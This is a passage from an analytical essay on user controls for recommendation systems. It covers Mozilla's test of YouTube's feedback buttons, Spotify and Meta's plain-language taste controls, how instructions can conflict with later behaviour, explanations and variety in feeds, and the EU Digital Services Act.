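Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, published in 2022 by the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, is probably the largest test of such buttons. It used data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. According to a news report, *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer: a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from their history. For a control group, it sent nothing. Because all the volunteers pressed the same button,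 differences in how annoyed they were could not explain differences between the groups.

YouTube's feedback controls each prevented fewer than half of unwanted recommendations. According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, pressing "dislike" prevented 12%, "not interested" prevented 11%, removing a video from the history prevented 29%, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43%. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people, of whom about 39% felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations and 23% reported mixed results.

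YouTube objected that the method did not account for how its controls work. The objection has some force, because a person who dislikes one video has not necessarily asked for fewer videos like it. Meta (2022) described a similar ambiguity on Facebook, where someone who clicks "show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Blocking a channel, the YouTube signal that did best, also had the clearest meaning, but it does nothing about similar videos from other channels.

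Mozilla's results are therefore stronger evidence that the buttons did not do what users wanted than that the buttons were broken. The volunteers had installed an extension made for people with complaints about YouTube, so they may have been harder to satisfy than most users. YouTube may also have changed its controls in the four years since.

### Exclusions and resets

Some controls let users correct the data a system learns from. Spotify's *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) explains that listeners had complained about recommendations based on music they played to fall asleep, to entertain their children or for guests at a party. Other listeners shared an account. In February 2023 the company added a button that reduces a playlist's effect on recommendations. The button addresses the problem Sen identified, because listeners can report that a choice did not reflect what they wanted.

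Spotify listeners can now exclude single tracks as well as playlists from their taste profile. According to Spotify's *Exclude a playlist or track from your taste profile*, however, a song on an excluded playlist still counts if the listener plays it from somewhere else, such as their liked songs. If a parent excludes a playlist of lullabies and then plays one of them from another list, that play still counts as a sign that they like lullabies.

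A reset goes further by discarding what the system has inferred. It could help when an early mistake has sustained itself, as when Nora's service stopped playing jazz after two tracks, but it would also discard everything the service had got right. Instagram offers a reset, then personalises recommendations again from the user's later behaviour. This would do little for Ida, because she would stop at the first quarrel in her new feed and soon have much the same profile as before.

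### Instructions in plain words

Ida could instead tell the system what she wants. Until recently this was difficult, because ranking systems represent content as lists of numbers that mean nothing to users. The head of Instagram explained in a post that large language models can now describe a cluster of similar posts in ordinary language. The app can then show users the interests it has inferred and let them correct the list. Social Media Today reports that Instagram began testing this control, Your Algorithm, on its short videos in October 2025 and later extended it to the main feed.

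Facebook added algorithm controls in October 2026 that accept written instructions. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that they cover both the main feed and short videos, and that Facebook promises an immediate response. When someone marks a post "interested" or "not interested", the app may also ask what they liked or disliked about it. The answer could show whether the user is tired of the topic, such as cars, or of the person who posted, such as a cousin.

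In September 2026, after a test in New Zealand, Spotify began offering a control called Taste Profile to paying adult listeners in the United States, according to Hypebot's *Spotify Now Lets Listeners Tell Its Algorithm What They Want* (2026). Listeners read a short description of their tastes and type what they would like to change. They can ask for more of a genre they have just discovered, or one they want to learn to enjoy, before they have played enough of it for the system to detect an interest.

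But these instructions are requests. Spotify's help page *Taste Profile* states that the feature can't apply rules such as "always show" or "never show" and affects only the recommendations on the home page. Spotify says the listener's input "helps determine" what the home page favours. Facebook combines instructions with the signals it already uses, according to Trattner's *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* (2026).

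Many instructions also expire. When Facebook introduced "show more" and "show less" buttons in 2022, each press affected the feed for 30 to 60 days, according to South China Morning Post's *Facebook seeks users’ help in improving its algorithm*. On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, people can make a request to the algorithm in a public post, but the request lasts only three days, as PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reported. Facebook gives extra weight to interests that people add, also for a limited period (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). A three-day limit suits someone who wants more posts about tonight's basketball game, but not someone who wants to stop seeing quarrels permanently.

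Some evidence suggests that surveying people improves recommendations. Meta reported that when it trained a model on survey answers about short videos, engagement rose by 5.2% in a test, while high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. In that test, the company did not have to choose between satisfying users and keeping them active. However, the survey asked whether videos matched users' interests, and Ida might truthfully answer that a quarrel matched hers. A written instruction can express a second-order desire that neither her viewing nor this survey would reveal.

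Researchers could adapt Mozilla's method to test whether companies act on such instructions. An extension would send some volunteers' written requests to the service and withhold others', and researchers would compare the two groups' feeds after a day, a month and a year.

### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

Suppose Ida writes to her video app, "Fewer clips of musicians arguing, please." The app scores each clip by the predicted probability that she will watch it to the end, and subtracts 0.40 from the score of anything she has asked to see less of. The table shows what could happen next.

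| Situation | Score of a quarrel | Score of a concert | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the request | 0.70 | 0.40 | Quarrel |
| Just after the request | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 | 0.40 | Concert |
| Later, if she has watched several quarrels that friends sent her | 0.85 − 0.40 = 0.45 | 0.40 | Quarrel |
| Later, if she has watched none but the adjustment has shrunk to 0.20 | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.40 | Quarrel |

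In the third row, the app treats her behaviour as evidence against her instruction. That is right if she has changed her mind. But she may have watched out of politeness to her friends. Or she may have given in to the habit she was trying to break, and then the app has overridden her instruction when she most needed it. The clips she watched are the same in all three cases, so they don't show which explanation is right. In the last row, the quarrels return even though she has done nothing.

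Trattner, who studies news recommender systems, gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing articles about the illness. He argues that when a user explicitly pauses or removes a topic, that choice should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, so reading one related article should not end it. A softer request to "show less" could remain adjustable, provided that the app makes the difference clear.

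A binding instruction can also go out of date. If Nora bans opera in January and is searching for arias by June, a service that still hides them is following a wish she no longer has. Her searches are better evidence that she has changed her mind than anything she watches because the service recommended it. They aren't conclusive, since Ida might search for quarrels late at night and regret it in the morning. It is probably safest to leave the instruction in place and ask the user at a calmer time whether it still stands.

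Even a system that perfectly obeyed a request to hide clips of musicians arguing would need to interpret it. It might have to decide, for example, whether a documentary about a band's break-up counts. Trattner suggests that the app should show how it has understood a request, let the user correct it, and explain what it will show instead of the hidden clips.

### Explanations

In 2019 Facebook added a "Why am I seeing this post?" button to its feed. Facebook's *More Clarity, More Control* (2019) described this as the first time the company had built information about its ranking into the app. Such explanations can reveal mistakes. If Nora learns that a service recommends thrillers because it has confused her account with someone else's, she can disregard its predictions. Explanations also support autonomy as historical accounts define it, since people can't accept or reject how they came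 to want something without knowing how it happened.

A reason to choose an item differs from the reason the system selected it. A shopping assistant may correctly explain that a dishwasher is quiet without mentioning that the shop earns more from it. Giving users reasons to choose an item can increase over-reliance. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people chose sponsored books far more often when the chatbot argued for them than when it only listed them first. Labels and a warning removed little of the effect.

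People want explanations in some settings. In *Recommendation-as-Experience*, Mahmud, Berkovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 168 people about conversational recommender systems in ten areas, including finance, housing, travel and clothes. Participants rated how important it was for a system to explain its choices, offer variety and respond to their emotions. They also compared situations with different stakes, such as a $10 purchase and a $1,000 one. Their priorities varied with the area and the value of the item, and some people consistently wanted more control over the conversation than others. Because the survey recorded stated wishes about imagined conversations, it doesn't show how people would use an explanation. Someone who asks for an explanation of a $1,000 purchase may read it carefully, or may feel reassured just by having it and check less.

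### Deciding before seeing a recommendation

Recommender systems can also reduce over-reliance by asking people for their own choice first. A shop could have Nora pick a charger, or at least write down what she needs, before it shows its suggestion. She would then notice if the suggestion didn't match, and she would keep some practice at choosing.

Banker and Khetani's headphone experiment gives a rough idea of how much protection this offers, because some participants chose a pair before seeing any recommendation. When the software then recommended an inferior pair, the share choosing a similar but better pair fell from 77% to 60%, so at least 22% of those who began with the better pair abandoned it. The experiment did not test the prompt itself, but it shows that people can make a good choice and still give it up. A shop might do better to show the two products side by side and point out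 how they differ.

In the sitcom experiment by Adomavicius and colleagues, people's ratings moved towards the displayed rating even when they saw it after the episode. A service that wants uninfluenced ratings should therefore hide its prediction until the user has submitted a rating. This would barely inconvenience the user and would keep the system from learning from its own predictions.

Deciding before seeing a recommendation takes time, and many people use recommendations to save time. A prompt to decide first would be excessive before every song, and people who met one before every purchase would probably learn to type anything to get past it. Such prompts make more sense for rare, expensive choices, such as a mortgage, where avoiding a mistake is worth an hour's thought.

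### Deliberate variety

Most feeds include some variety by design. Meta says Facebook's ranking reduces the chance of several posts in a row from the same group or page and mixes in recommended posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The aim is partly to help people discover more about their interests.

Rules like these guarantee variety only in what they measure. Ten clips of the same quarrel from ten different accounts would satisfy a rule requiring varied sources. Tom's service plays him little but slow piano music. To protect him, the rule would have to cover genres, and the service would have to play unfamiliar music from outside his usual genres often enough for him to get used to it. Such a rule could counter both an unwanted narrowing of taste and the loss of self-knowledge that Rafieian and Zuo simulated when they tested random withholding. In Knight's model, however, too much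 randomness wastes the information the service has.

Field results suggest that we should expect only modest benefits from making recommendations more varied. When Liu and colleagues replaced slanted recommendations with balanced ones on a copy of YouTube, the change affected what people watched much more than what they thought. Sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform in effect added variety by accident, and late-night use rose. Luo and colleagues attribute the increase to what the system learned from the new data. A company could therefore add variety and end up with a feed that is harder to leave.

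### Directions that keep drivers learning

Navigation apps usually give directions by distance, such as "turn left in 200 metres". A landmark-based direction, such as "turn left at the church with the green dome", makes the driver look at the street and notice a landmark they can also use without the phone. The aim is to reduce how much the app interferes with learning the route and perhaps, in the long run, with navigation skill.

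In the study by Kapaj and colleagues, the walkers who remembered buildings after two years had used a map with landmarks, but there was no comparison group with an ordinary map. Landmarks may also not be enough to develop spatial memory, because "turn left at the church" is a stimulus-response instruction, like going left on seeing the pyramids in Dahmani and Bohbot's maze. A driver could learn a dozen such turns and still not know where the church is in relation to the station. To develop spatial memory, directions would have to connect places, for example by adding that the left turn leads towards the river, or by showing the whole route on a map before the trip.

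Navigation apps could also give less guidance. People in Topete and colleagues' survey used the apps more for journey times and traffic than for turn-by-turn directions, so a mode that only warned of traffic jams might suit many of them. On foot, where a wrong guess is harmless, the app could ask users which way to go before showing them. Researchers could compare these designs by randomly assigning people to use one for several months, then testing how well everyone finds their way around an unfamiliar town without an app.

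### Choosing a ranking system

All these features leave the company in charge of the ranking, though some people would prefer to let users choose a different ranking system. A writer for The Markup, tired of pressing "Don't recommend channel" on their son's YouTube page, wished for a menu of recommendation systems, including one run by a trusted maths or chess channel. Jack Dorsey suggested an app store for algorithms when he ran Twitter, according to The Independent's *Facebook announces new comment and sorting tools*.

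A small version of this exists on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, which Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta developed. Anyone with a Bluesky account can use it to see and change how their own feed works.

If users could switch to another company's ranking without leaving their friends, companies would have to compete for them. This could protect people from rankings that favour the shop's interests or promote content that is hard to stop consuming and that they later regret. But users would need to recognise which ranking is better for them. In Schleef's experiment they did so only weakly, and in the UK headphone shops people found every ranking equally trustworthy. Reviews by independent testers might help, as they do for dishwashers. Competition could also favour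 the rankings people find hardest to stop using, if those are the ones they choose late at night.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires some disclosure and some choice. As Trattner explains, Article 27 makes online platforms describe the main parameters of their recommender systems, the factors that most affect the order, and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several orderings, users must be able to switch between them directly. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines that the EU has designated as very large to offer a version of each recommender system that works without profiling, which means it can't rank items by what the company has inferred about the person. They could comply by listing posts in chronological order.

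Neither article requires a full reset or gives Ida a right to have her instruction obeyed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors go further, recommending complete and permanent resets, as well as feedback controls with swift, direct and lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when assessing whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect children.

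The Commission is also preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which was still unfinished in November 2026. Its work on the law covers unfair personalisation, and Trattner sees the law as a chance to make platforms honour an explicit pause or removal for as long as they promised.

Meta has agreed to new features and settings for teenagers after facing the attorneys general of almost all US states. DiResta and Kramer's article contrasts this with the company's long-standing position that making its apps much safer would break them. The agreement is evidence that the features are feasible, but it does not establish whether they help teenagers.

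### The case against mandates

One objection to legal requirements is that people would lose something useful. In the UK headphone experiment, people were less likely to find their best match with the random ranking than with the consumer-focused or even the commercially focused ranking. This result is a strong argument against banning personalised ranking, but a weaker one against Article 38, which adds an option and keeps the personalised feed for anyone who wants it.

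Critics also doubt that many people would use the controls. A journalist at Social Media Today predicts that few Instagram users will adjust their topics, because most want to open the app and start scrolling. One of the few available figures comes from X, where 24% of participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues had been using the chronological feed. They had volunteered for a study in the United States, so the figure may not hold for X's users as a whole, let alone for Europeans offered a feed under Article 38.

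Low use is hard to interpret. People may leave a control alone because they like their feed, because they have never found the setting, or because they tried it and nothing happened. The Mozilla survey makes the last explanation plausible. When Allcott and colleagues offered people binding limits on phone use, 78% set them. If few people will ever open the settings, that is as much a reason to regulate the default feed as a reason not to regulate the controls. Trattner accepts that better controls can't replace safe defaults.

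The alternative feed may also be poor. A list of the most popular items, for example, can be dull for anyone with unusual tastes. A company that earns more from its personalised feed has little reason to improve the alternative. Users who find it tedious might return to the personalised feed, and the company could then cite their return as proof that they prefer to be profiled. A law could require the alternative to be good, but regulators would struggle to define "good" for a feed that is not allowed to be based on the user's tastes.

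It would be easier to hold companies to what their own controls promise, because a regulator could check this without deciding what people ought to watch. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic comes back before the agreed date, and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often compared with a suitable baseline.
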